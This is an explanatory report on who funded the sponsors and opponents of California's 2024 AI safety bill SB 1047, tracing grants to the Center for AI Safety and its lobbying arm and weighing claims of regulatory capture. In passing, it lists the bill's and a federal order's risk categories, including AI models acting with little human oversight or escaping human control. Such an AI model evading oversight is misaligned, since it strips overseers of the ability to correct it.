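# Who funded each side of the SB 1047 fight, and whose interests shaped the bill's thresholds

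## The bill, its sponsors and the meaning of regulatory capture

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the fight over it was about money. Opponents said that wealthy donors from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, had bought the bill through an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. Supporters said that technology companies and venture capital firms were buying its defeat.

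### What the bill required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models", which in the final version mainly meant models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, holds the full text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training, a developer would have to protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of it. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance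 every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the developer would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

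The Attorney General would mainly be responsible for enforcing the bill. If a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but that part would take effect only if the Legislature later funded it.

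A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations under the act, including annual updates to the compute threshold. One seat was for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and one for an expert in AI safety, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Scholars usually look for capture in such boards, in the years after a law takes effect. SB 1047 never took effect, so any capture must have happened in the drafting of the bill or in its defeat.

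### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April was in some ways harsher than the final one. It created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their safety judgements under penalty of perjury. But it exempted them from many duties if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model.

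The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that removed the exemption and required outside audits. Its staff were openly sympathetic to the bill, writing that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill.

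On 15 August Wiener amended the bill again in response to advice from industry. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" against critical harm to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate, which had to approve the changes, did so the next day by 30 votes to 9. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine since May, although the bill had become milder.

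Newsom then vetoed the bill. One of his objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that it picked out models by their size and cost without considering where people used them. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* puts at 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The August vote had cleared that mark in the Senate but fallen six short in the Assembly, and the veto stood.

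### Authors and sponsors

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In the California legislature that member is called the author, and the State Senate defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Wiener was SB 1047's author. He proposed amendments, managed the bill on the Senate floor and could have dropped it at any point. Its sponsors were three outside organisations with no vote on it.

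Sponsors still do a great deal of work on a bill. In *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, LeBov and Micheli (2023), two Sacramento lobbying specialists, tell lobbyists with a sponsored bill that "the bill is truly your responsibility". They say the sponsor researches the problem, often drafts the language, and looks for a legislator willing to carry the bill as its author, a choice they call one of the sponsor's most critical tasks. After the bill is introduced, the sponsor meets committee staff and the governor's office, recruits allies, prepares witnesses and bargains with opponents.

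If an outside group helped to write SB 1047, that was ordinary practice. *Groups as Lawmakers*, by the political scientist Mary Kroeger (2022), examined California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40 per cent of the bills introduced and on more than 60 per cent of those that became law. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills. Some of that difference may reflect groups choosing winnable causes, which matching can only partly correct for, but the sponsors' work probably has some effect too. The practice isn't harmless just because it is common. State law doesn't require legislators to name sponsors, but by strong custom they do, even when the name is awkward. The analysis of one bill from the 2001–2002 session lists the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company.

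SB 1047 had three sponsors with different backgrounds. One, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Another, Encode Justice, is a youth-led group that wants AI companies and policymakers to put people first. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 at age 15, according to KQED's *Meet the 19-Year-Old From Silicon Valley Leading the Youth-Led Charge on AI*.

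Economic Security California Action works on economic inequality and corporate power. In its announcement of the bill, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the group led with CalCompute and complained that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market. It mentioned safety testing further down. That difference in emphasis counts against treating the sponsors as a single interest.

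### Nonprofits, grants and lobbying payments

Much of the money behind the sponsors passed through nonprofits, which US tax law classifies by section number. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has no such limit on lobbying, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, allows lobbying to be its only activity if the legislation relates to its purpose.

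Groups that want both advantages often run both a (c)(3) and a (c)(4). CAIS is a (c)(3), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes itself as a (c)(4). Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national body that ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* lists as a social welfare organisation whose donors get no deduction. The pairing is lawful and common on every side of American politics, but a gift to the charity is separate from a gift to its lobbying arm, even when the two share a name.

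A grant is also different from a lobbying payment. A grant is a gift from a foundation or other donor to an organisation, for a named project or general running costs. The donor may give it years before any bill exists, and may have no say over which bills the organisation later supports. A lobbying payment is money an organisation spends to influence legislators or officials, such as a staff lobbyist's salary or an outside firm's fee. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report these payments, and publishes the reports in a database called Cal-Access.

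Lobbying reports usually show who paid the lobbyist but not who funded the payer. A philanthropist who funds the group that hires the lobbyist therefore does not appear in Cal-Access, and researchers have to look in tax returns and foundations' grant lists. A company that lobbies out of its revenue has no hidden funder, but its filings do little to show how much of its lobbying went to a particular bill. Grants on one side and lobbying payments on the other are different things, so their totals are not directly comparable.

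### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its modern form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas the older view was that governments regulate to protect the public from industry. The state can give an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices, and in exchange politicians get votes and money. The public puts up little resistance because each consumer loses too little to bother organising, while each firm stands to gain a lot. As one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s and found that they were tighter where railways had more to lose from competition by road.

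Stigler's theory suggests that AI safety rules could favor large companies, which can absorb the cost of compliance, over startups, which may not be able to. But the people who campaign for such rules are often not the companies that would gain from them. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how both groups can end up supporting the same rule, using the example of laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to keep the law in place, without the two groups having to coordinate.

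Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the scheme to AI in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were executives who hoped regulation would protect their companies from startups and open-source rivals. Andreessen went further than Yandle and wrote that anyone who drew a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger too.

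That last step is weak because a foundation that worries about AI will naturally pay people who already share the worry, so the payment is little evidence of whether they are sincere. The same reasoning would discredit Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and went on to oppose SB 1047. Yandle's model explains well why odd coalitions form and last, but it can't show that a given law came from the bootleggers, because almost every law makes money for somebody.

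In their 2013 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that people allege capture far too readily, often only because an industry liked a rule. Under their definition, anyone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest was, in terms that others could dispute. They then have to show that policy shifted away from it towards a special interest group's interests, and that the group meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss had regulated industries in mind, so applying their test to philanthropists means reading "industry" as any organised private interest. That is a stretch, but a fair one if both accusations are to face the same standard.

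The two sides were closer on the public interest than their rhetoric suggested. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and Wiener's office presented the bill as protecting innovation as well as the public. Both men would probably have accepted a rule that reduced the risk of catastrophe without needlessly burdening useful AI, but they disagreed about whether SB 1047 was such a rule.

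The charge of regulatory capture against the effective altruists is hard to support because capture requires a shift away from the public interest. If donors believed that the public needed a safety law and then got one drafted, they obtained what they wanted, but that alone isn't such a shift. The accusers need to identify a provision that served the donors, or companies close to them, at everyone else's expense, and to link the money to that provision.

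The case against the technology industry involves a clearer shift in policy, because a bill that both houses had passed did not become law. Carpenter calls influence that weakens or removes regulation "corrosive capture". The companies' intent is also clear, since they lobby against a bill to stop or soften it. It is harder to show that their lobbying caused the veto. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement Senator Scott Wiener's office released on the day of the veto, quoted Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, as saying that the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Olle may have been right, but Newsom could also have vetoed the bill because of his own doubts about it.

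## Where the bill's three sponsors got their money

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors took money from donors close to effective altruism. One such donor probably supplied most of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's budget. The same person gave Encode Justice a small grant. No such donor appears in the public record for Economic Security California Action, though its finances are the hardest of the three to trace. The largest gifts came before Wiener introduced the bill and went to a research charity with limited freedom to lobby, so the dates and terms of the gifts matter as much as the amounts.

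### Open Philanthropy's four grants to CAIS

Critics of the bill pointed most often to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In July 2024 the technology publication Pirate Wires put Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at around $10 million. Dean Ball wrote in a hostile essay for the same outlet, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, that CAIS had already received "nearly $10m" when Wiener turned to it for help.

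Both figures are too low. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS, worth $12.5 million in all. The largest was $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. A February 2023 grant of $1,433,000 was for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on making AI models robust to attack, and prizes for safety competitions, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4,025,729 for general support that April. The two general-support grants add up to $9.2 million, which may be where the critics' number came from.

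The last grant was $1,866,559 in October 2023. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as about one year of operating support from a departing funder. Open Philanthropy's notice, *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, gives no reason for the exit. A year of support would have lasted until around October 2024, the month after Newsom's veto, so the grant helped keep CAIS open throughout the campaign. But a funder using CAIS to get a law passed would have had little reason to announce its departure four months before the bill was introduced.

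All four grants went to the charity, not the Action Fund. US tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, but a charity can spend general support on lobbying, up to its own limit. Open Philanthropy's money therefore paid for the organisation that Wiener consulted, and perhaps for a little lobbying, while other funds paid for most of the campaign.

### The FTX payments

An earlier donor to CAIS was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was one of effective altruism's biggest funders until FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt company told a Delaware court that FTX had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. They wanted permission to subpoena CAIS for its records. PYMNTS's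 *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* quotes their complaint that CAIS had rejected earlier requests.

Both outlets describe the payer as FTX and don't mention the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's grantmaking arm, so it isn't clear whether the money came through that fund or another part of the business.

The payments are also hard to reconcile with CAIS's accounts. The nonprofit data service Cause IQ lists CAIS's total 2022 revenue as $6,660,060. The FTX money and Open Philanthropy's November grant total $11.7 million, so CAIS can't have recorded both in full as income for that year. It may have counted the Open Philanthropy grant in 2023, or treated some of the FTX money as a debt it might have to repay.

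The estate had until November 2024 to sue the recipients of FTX's gifts, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on an effective altruism forum. After that, grantees were safe from lawsuits unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. It remains unclear whether CAIS kept the money, returned it or settled. The last payment came about 17 months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and before the Action Fund existed.

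### Why CAIS created the Action Fund

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024, as quoted by Pirate Wires, that CAIS set up the fund "partially because we were getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". He said CAIS wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" than a charity could. Calvin slightly overstated the restriction on charities, which may do some lobbying.

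The order of events helps show who recruited whom. Pirate Wires described it in an article mainly about a possible conflict of interest for Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, over his safety company Gray Swan. After Calvin contacted the outlet, the editors added a note revising the order. According to the note, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill.

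That note isn't quite consistent about the order of events. The editors quote Calvin as saying that CAIS created the Action Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor", but they put the invitation after the fund's creation. The order affects whether CAIS built its lobbying arm with this particular bill in view, though both versions begin with an approach from Wiener.

The Action Fund formed in July 2023, according to its first tax return, which the data site Intellispect reproduces. The IRS confirmed its status that September, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*. Calvin also said that Wiener published a statement of intent for a bill in mid-2023 and then asked all three future co-sponsors to help develop it. If that is right, the Action Fund formed around the time Wiener was looking for partners.

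This account fits poorly with the idea that donors built a lobbying group and then looked for a legislator. It is weaker evidence because it comes from Calvin, who was paid to promote the bill. But he had a reason to play down how closely CAIS's plans followed Wiener's, and he volunteered the connection anyway.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Action Fund's budget

The Action Fund's main known donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for him and a few other donors. Assessors estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software turns their estimates into suggested grants. Tallinn decides how much weight each assessor gets and can adjust the result. The fund has also given to the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other effective altruist (EA) groups, so it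 is fair to call Tallinn an EA-linked donor.

His first known gift to the Action Fund was $600,000 in the second half of 2023, paid through Survival and Flourishing Corp., a sister company of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It was an advance, paid before the fund's assessors had finished (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They later recommended only $420,000, but under the fund's rules the larger advance stood. The fund's running list still shows $420,000, so totals based on it are $180,000 too low.

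In 2024 Tallinn gave the Action Fund another $1,000,000 outside the regular round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round later that year added $1,621,000, the largest award of the round, of which $1,120,000 had already gone out in advances, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The main panel of assessors recommended nearly all of this money, and a separate panel on fairness recommended nothing for the Action Fund.

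The Action Fund's revenue grew accordingly. In 2023 it raised $718,870, spent $139,139 and paid no outside lobbyists. In 2024 it raised $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762, according to the tax return reproduced on Siviq, another data site. It had $1.9 million in cash at the end of the year. With two employees and a budget of $139,139, the Action Fund didn't have much money to spend while Wiener's office was preparing the bill, although staff at CAIS could have helped.

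The Action Fund's 2024 return lists $501,237 for outside lobbyists. That sum covers both Sacramento and Washington, because the form doesn't require separate figures and the Action Fund describes its work as both federal and state. It is therefore the most the Action Fund could have paid outside lobbyists for SB 1047 that year. The Action Fund also spent $476,914 on lawyers, $765,098 on other contractors and $570,202 on its four employees, including Calvin, and some of that must have gone toward the bill. The only firm upper limit on its campaign spending for the year is its total spending of $2.4 million.

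Tallinn's share can only be estimated. The Action Fund received $4.25 million in contributions from its founding to the end of 2024, and his listed grants for that period total $3.22 million. About $0.5 million of the grant money was still unpaid when the fund announced its 2024 round, and may have arrived in 2025. He probably supplied between two-thirds and three-quarters of the contributions, if the two 2024 entries are separate gifts, as the list presents them. The return has "restricted" in the spaces for contributors' names, so the match between his grants and the Action Fund's income is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

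CAIS itself got a further $3.4 million from Tallinn in 2023 and 2024, all for general support except $300,000 in 2024 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in the fund's 2026 round, and the two men jointly funded dozens of grants. The grant to CAIS came from Tallinn alone, so Moskovitz's side seems to have stopped funding CAIS, as it said it would.

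The charity and its lobbying arm also shared people. Hendrycks ran CAIS and was president of the Action Fund, where he worked about five hours a week without pay. In 2024 the Action Fund received donated services and facilities worth $98,798. CAIS is the most likely donor, but the tax return doesn't list one.

### Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action

Encode Justice had one small documented link to the same circle of donors. Tallinn's 2024 round awarded it $50,000 for general support, of which only $10,000 had been paid when the fund announced the results. The payment went through another charity, the March On Foundation. When a group is funded this way, its income and spending are usually recorded in the host's accounts, so Encode Justice's total budget and lobbying costs for 2024 are difficult to isolate.

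In 2025 Tallinn gave a much larger grant, $516,000, directly to Encode AI Corporation, the group's later name. That money can't have paid for the SB 1047 campaign, which ended in September 2024. The grant is better evidence that the fight over the bill brought Encode to AI safety donors' attention than that those donors had created it.

Economic Security California Action came from a different part of politics. Its national parent, the Economic Security Project, grew out of work on guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments without conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the California group or its national affiliates between 2022 and 2026, and the critics who traced CAIS's donors did not name an effective altruist donor among these groups' funders.

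Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a similar account after the veto. He joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and called it a generic progressive nonprofit that had come up with CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster. He said somebody had apparently made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety provisions. Alexander relied on anonymous sources in the pro-bill camp. He was also one of the six assessors on the main panel of Tallinn's 2024 round, which recommended $1,508,000 for the Action Fund. He is therefore a biased source on the bill as a whole, but a useful one on what his own side did and didn't fund or propose.

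There is no public figure for what the California group spent on SB 1047 alone. Its national parent's tax return would cover work on many issues in several states.

The table below lists the known gifts to the three sponsors, and to CAIS, up to the end of 2024.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | CAIS | $6,500,000 | May–September 2022 | Not stated in reports of the court filing |
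| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5,160,000 | November 2022 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,433,000 | February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4,025,729 | April 2023 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $22,000 | First half of 2023 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,866,559 | October 2023 | About a year of running costs; limited lobbying |
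| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $909,000 | Second half of 2023 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | Action Fund | $600,000 | Second half of 2023 | General support; unlimited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $1,000,000 | 2024 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $300,000 | 2024 | Research relevant to export controls |
| Jaan Tallinn | Action Fund | $1,000,000 | 2024 | General support; unlimited lobbying |
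| Jaan Tallinn | CAIS | $1,146,000 | Second half of 2024 | General support; limited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | Action Fund | $1,621,000 | Second half of 2024 | General support; unlimited lobbying |
| Jaan Tallinn | Encode Justice, through the March On Foundation | $50,000 | Second half of 2024 | General support; limited lobbying |
| None identified | Economic Security California Action | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

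CAIS also received $22,000 in 2024 from the donor Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety organisation, in a funding round on computer hardware.

### What the donors did not have to disclose

Most of the information in that table is available because the donors chose to publish their grants. US law lets charities and social welfare organisations keep contributors' names out of the public copies of their tax returns, and since 2020 the IRS hasn't required social welfare organisations to report those names at all. Private foundations do have to list their grants, so the public would probably have learned of Good Ventures' payments anyway. Tallinn's would have been much harder to trace, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund sends some of its money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity that makes the payment in its own name.

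The rules therefore make donors who disclose their giving look more influential than those who don't. Critics could easily add up Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS, but nobody can do the same for gifts to Economic Security California Action. The published lists show no effective altruist donor behind that group, though a private gift could be missing from them. The group's history and priorities make such a gift unlikely but still possible.

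In his essay, Ball also tried to connect the money to Wiener himself. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Ball argued that this relationship predated AI and helped explain Wiener's loyalty to the safety groups. The grants may well have brought Wiener into contact with effective altruists. But they were for housing work, a cause Wiener already championed, and Ball offers no evidence that they affected Wiener's view of AI.

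None of the published grants to the sponsors lists SB 1047 as its purpose. But Tallinn more than quadrupled his support for the Action Fund in 2024, and the group was publicly co-sponsoring the bill for most of that year, so he or his assessors must have known that the money would help pay for that work. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, made all of its grants to CAIS before anyone outside Wiener's circle could read the bill's text.

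## The claim that effective-altruist money wrote the bill

The critics who traced these grants argued that rich donors who feared AI might wipe out humanity funded CAIS, which set up a lobbying arm. In their account, the lobbying arm then wrote SB 1047, and the bill regulated the danger the donors feared. Brandon Gorrell made the central charge in the July 2024 Pirate Wires article on Dan Hendrycks, where he claimed the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Ball repeated the phrase in his essay and called Hendrycks "the intellectual driving force behind SB 1047".

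Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-linked groups backing the bill, Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, in Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, went further, saying the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors" and accusing those donors of paying the co-sponsor's salaries.

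Ball's version is the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to have been bribed or dishonest. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators felt they had to act on AI but knew little about it. They turned to the groups already working on AI policy, which drew most of their staff and money from effective altruism, because those groups were "the only ones who showed up". In Washington, Ball argued, the Senate corrected for this with its Insight Forums, a series of meetings with more than 150 people from industry, universities, unions and civil rights groups. Sacramento had no such process, so Wiener heard mainly from one school of thought. On this view, the money influenced the bill by paying for experts years earlier, when nobody else had a reason to hire any.

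Less is publicly known about who paid the critics. Tan had a clear interest, since Y Combinator invests in startups and campaigned against the bill. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a charity and think tank affiliated with George Mason University. Like CAIS, Mercatus may keep its donors' names out of its public tax returns. This doesn't make Ball's argument wrong, but anyone who discounts Calvin's word because of his employer should discount Ball's too.

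### Who drafted the text

The first parts of the accusation are largely true, and the main dispute is over the drafting. Donors close to effective altruism funded CAIS and the Action Fund. The critics concentrated on Open Philanthropy and paid too little attention to Tallinn, whose money went more directly into the campaign. CAIS created a lobbying arm, though partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking it for help.

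Gorrell's article cites no draft, email or witness to show that the Action Fund wrote the bill. Gorrell infers authorship from the group's role as co-sponsor and from Hendrycks's clear knowledge of the text. Hendrycks posted a long defence of the bill's provisions soon after Wiener introduced it, and testified for it in July. But the article also quotes Calvin, who said the sponsors provided "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

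Calvin was speaking in May 2024 on *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in which Ball also took part. In the show's own transcript, which is full of errors, Calvin mentions "amendment to language" as well as technical advice. Gorrell left that phrase out, although it supports his case by suggesting that the sponsors proposed wording as well as answering questions. Calvin was more open in August, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that the sponsors had worked on "putting additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. Astral Codex Ten, relying on sources who supported the bill, likewise credits the three sponsors with "much of its specifics".

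In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an intent bill, which sets out what a legislator hopes to enact without imposing any duties. He had therefore publicly committed himself to regulating AI safety before SB 1047 had a text. But he had already approached CAIS when he published SB 294, so CAIS may have helped him reach the idea.

Wiener seems to have got the idea through conversation. *The New York Times*, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, traced it to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where he listened to young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. Scott Alexander adds that somebody once asked an ex-girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office, and heard months later that he had taken it to heart. Critics are right that Wiener picked up his concern from a community in which effective altruists were prominent,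 but no grant is needed to explain conversations like these.

The bill's content also counts against the idea that CAIS could write whatever it wanted. Ball himself reported that CAIS had proposed stringent rules in 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. According to Calvin, many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability (which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful) or government testing of models, and the bill contained none of these. This isn't conclusive, because a lobby may ask for less than it wants to get something passed. But somebody was weighing the safety groups' preferences against what the Legislature would accept, which is the job of a bill's author. The bill's CalCompute provision also did not come from the safety groups.

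Industry changed the text too. Wiener told Goldman he had adopted some of the amendments companies suggested and rejected others. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and opposed the bill, had spoken to Wiener and felt the changes did not address the concerns of people in technology. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, offered its support in exchange for a long list of changes, and Calvin said Wiener's side made "a good fraction" of them.

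Most likely, the sponsors supplied much of the detailed language in the February version, with the Action Fund contributing the most on safety, and Wiener and his legislative director decided what went in. Gorrell's phrase describes the sponsors' role in the drafting better than it describes who made the decisions, and it fits the February text better than the August one.

### Whose risks the bill covered

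The bill did address the kind of danger the donors cared about. Alexander, who supported it, described it as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophe", an event that could destroy humanity or its future. But the bill's author, Wiener, and its sponsors Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice all told Lovely (2024), for *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. The bill's definition of critical harm is consistent with their account.

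Chau dismissed this as rebranding. In a later post, From the New World argued that effective altruists had begun presenting their campaign to slow AI as one against bioterrorism. Its best evidence was a remark by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The institute said many people at other safety groups agreed with it in private but gave the public "the watered-down version of the message".

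The remark is good evidence that some advocates held stronger views than they expressed, but weaker evidence about SB 1047, because a bill imposes the same duties whatever its backers privately believe. Calvin traced the bill's categories of harm to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that escape human control. Ball thought the order itself reflected "doomer thought" ("doomer" is a derisive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). But if the same donors were also behind the federal order, almost any safety rule would confirm the theory.

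### Belief, profit and capture

Supporters often answer that an ideological donor doesn't profit from the rule, whereas a railway that lobbies for limits on lorries earns more when it wins. A philanthropist who pays for AI safety work gets only a world that he or she thinks is safer. That is broadly right, but Tallinn and Moskovitz both had money in Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered. Tallinn led the company's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Anthropic, however, asked Wiener to soften the bill and stayed neutral while it bargained. An investor who wanted only a return would have had little reason to fund a campaign for duties that the company thought too heavy, unless he expected them to hurt its rivals more.

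Outside groups routinely draft bills in Sacramento, as Kroeger's figures show. This answers a charge of impropriety, but it doesn't settle whether these particular sponsors had too much influence.

Supporters also point to the breadth of the coalition. When the bill reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the staff analysis already listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in support. Calvin named the Service Employees International Union (one of the largest unions in the country), the Latino Community Foundation and two AI startups, Imbue and Notion. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and Elon Musk also backed the bill. A poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found Californians in favor by 62 per cent to 25.

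Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred actors, that they knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some supported the bill while dismissing that risk altogether. He is probably right about some of them. Alexander read SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom as mostly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. But members of political coalitions normally want different things, and their differences make the bill look less like the project of one small set of donors. The endorsements are poor evidence of who wrote the bill, because most came after the text existed.

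Ball asked why Wiener, an ambitious politician who represents San Francisco, would alienate the technology industry for a small group of advocates, and answered that effective altruists had influenced him for years. Lovely quotes an unnamed person working on the bill who said Wiener had lost friends and political partners over it and "actually thinks the risks are real". Sincere belief is the simpler explanation, because Wiener has a long record of unusual bills, on subjects from psychedelic drugs to 4 a.m. closing times for bars, and nobody has needed to cite donors to explain them.

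Critics can accept all of this and still say that Wiener was captured by a belief rather than a bribe. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the law professor James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's view of the world because they identify with its people, respect their status or move in the same social circles. Kwak had in mind bankers and their regulators in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but the salons and the expert advisers fit the pattern well. Ball also saw a more ordinary interest in jobs, arguing that people who help to write a law are well placed to be hired as its gatekeepers. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking".

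The August amendments considerably weakened Ball's point about gatekeeping. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed staff with safety expertise. From the New World replied that the Board of Frontier Models was the same thing under a new name, but only one of that board's nine seats was for an expert in AI safety.

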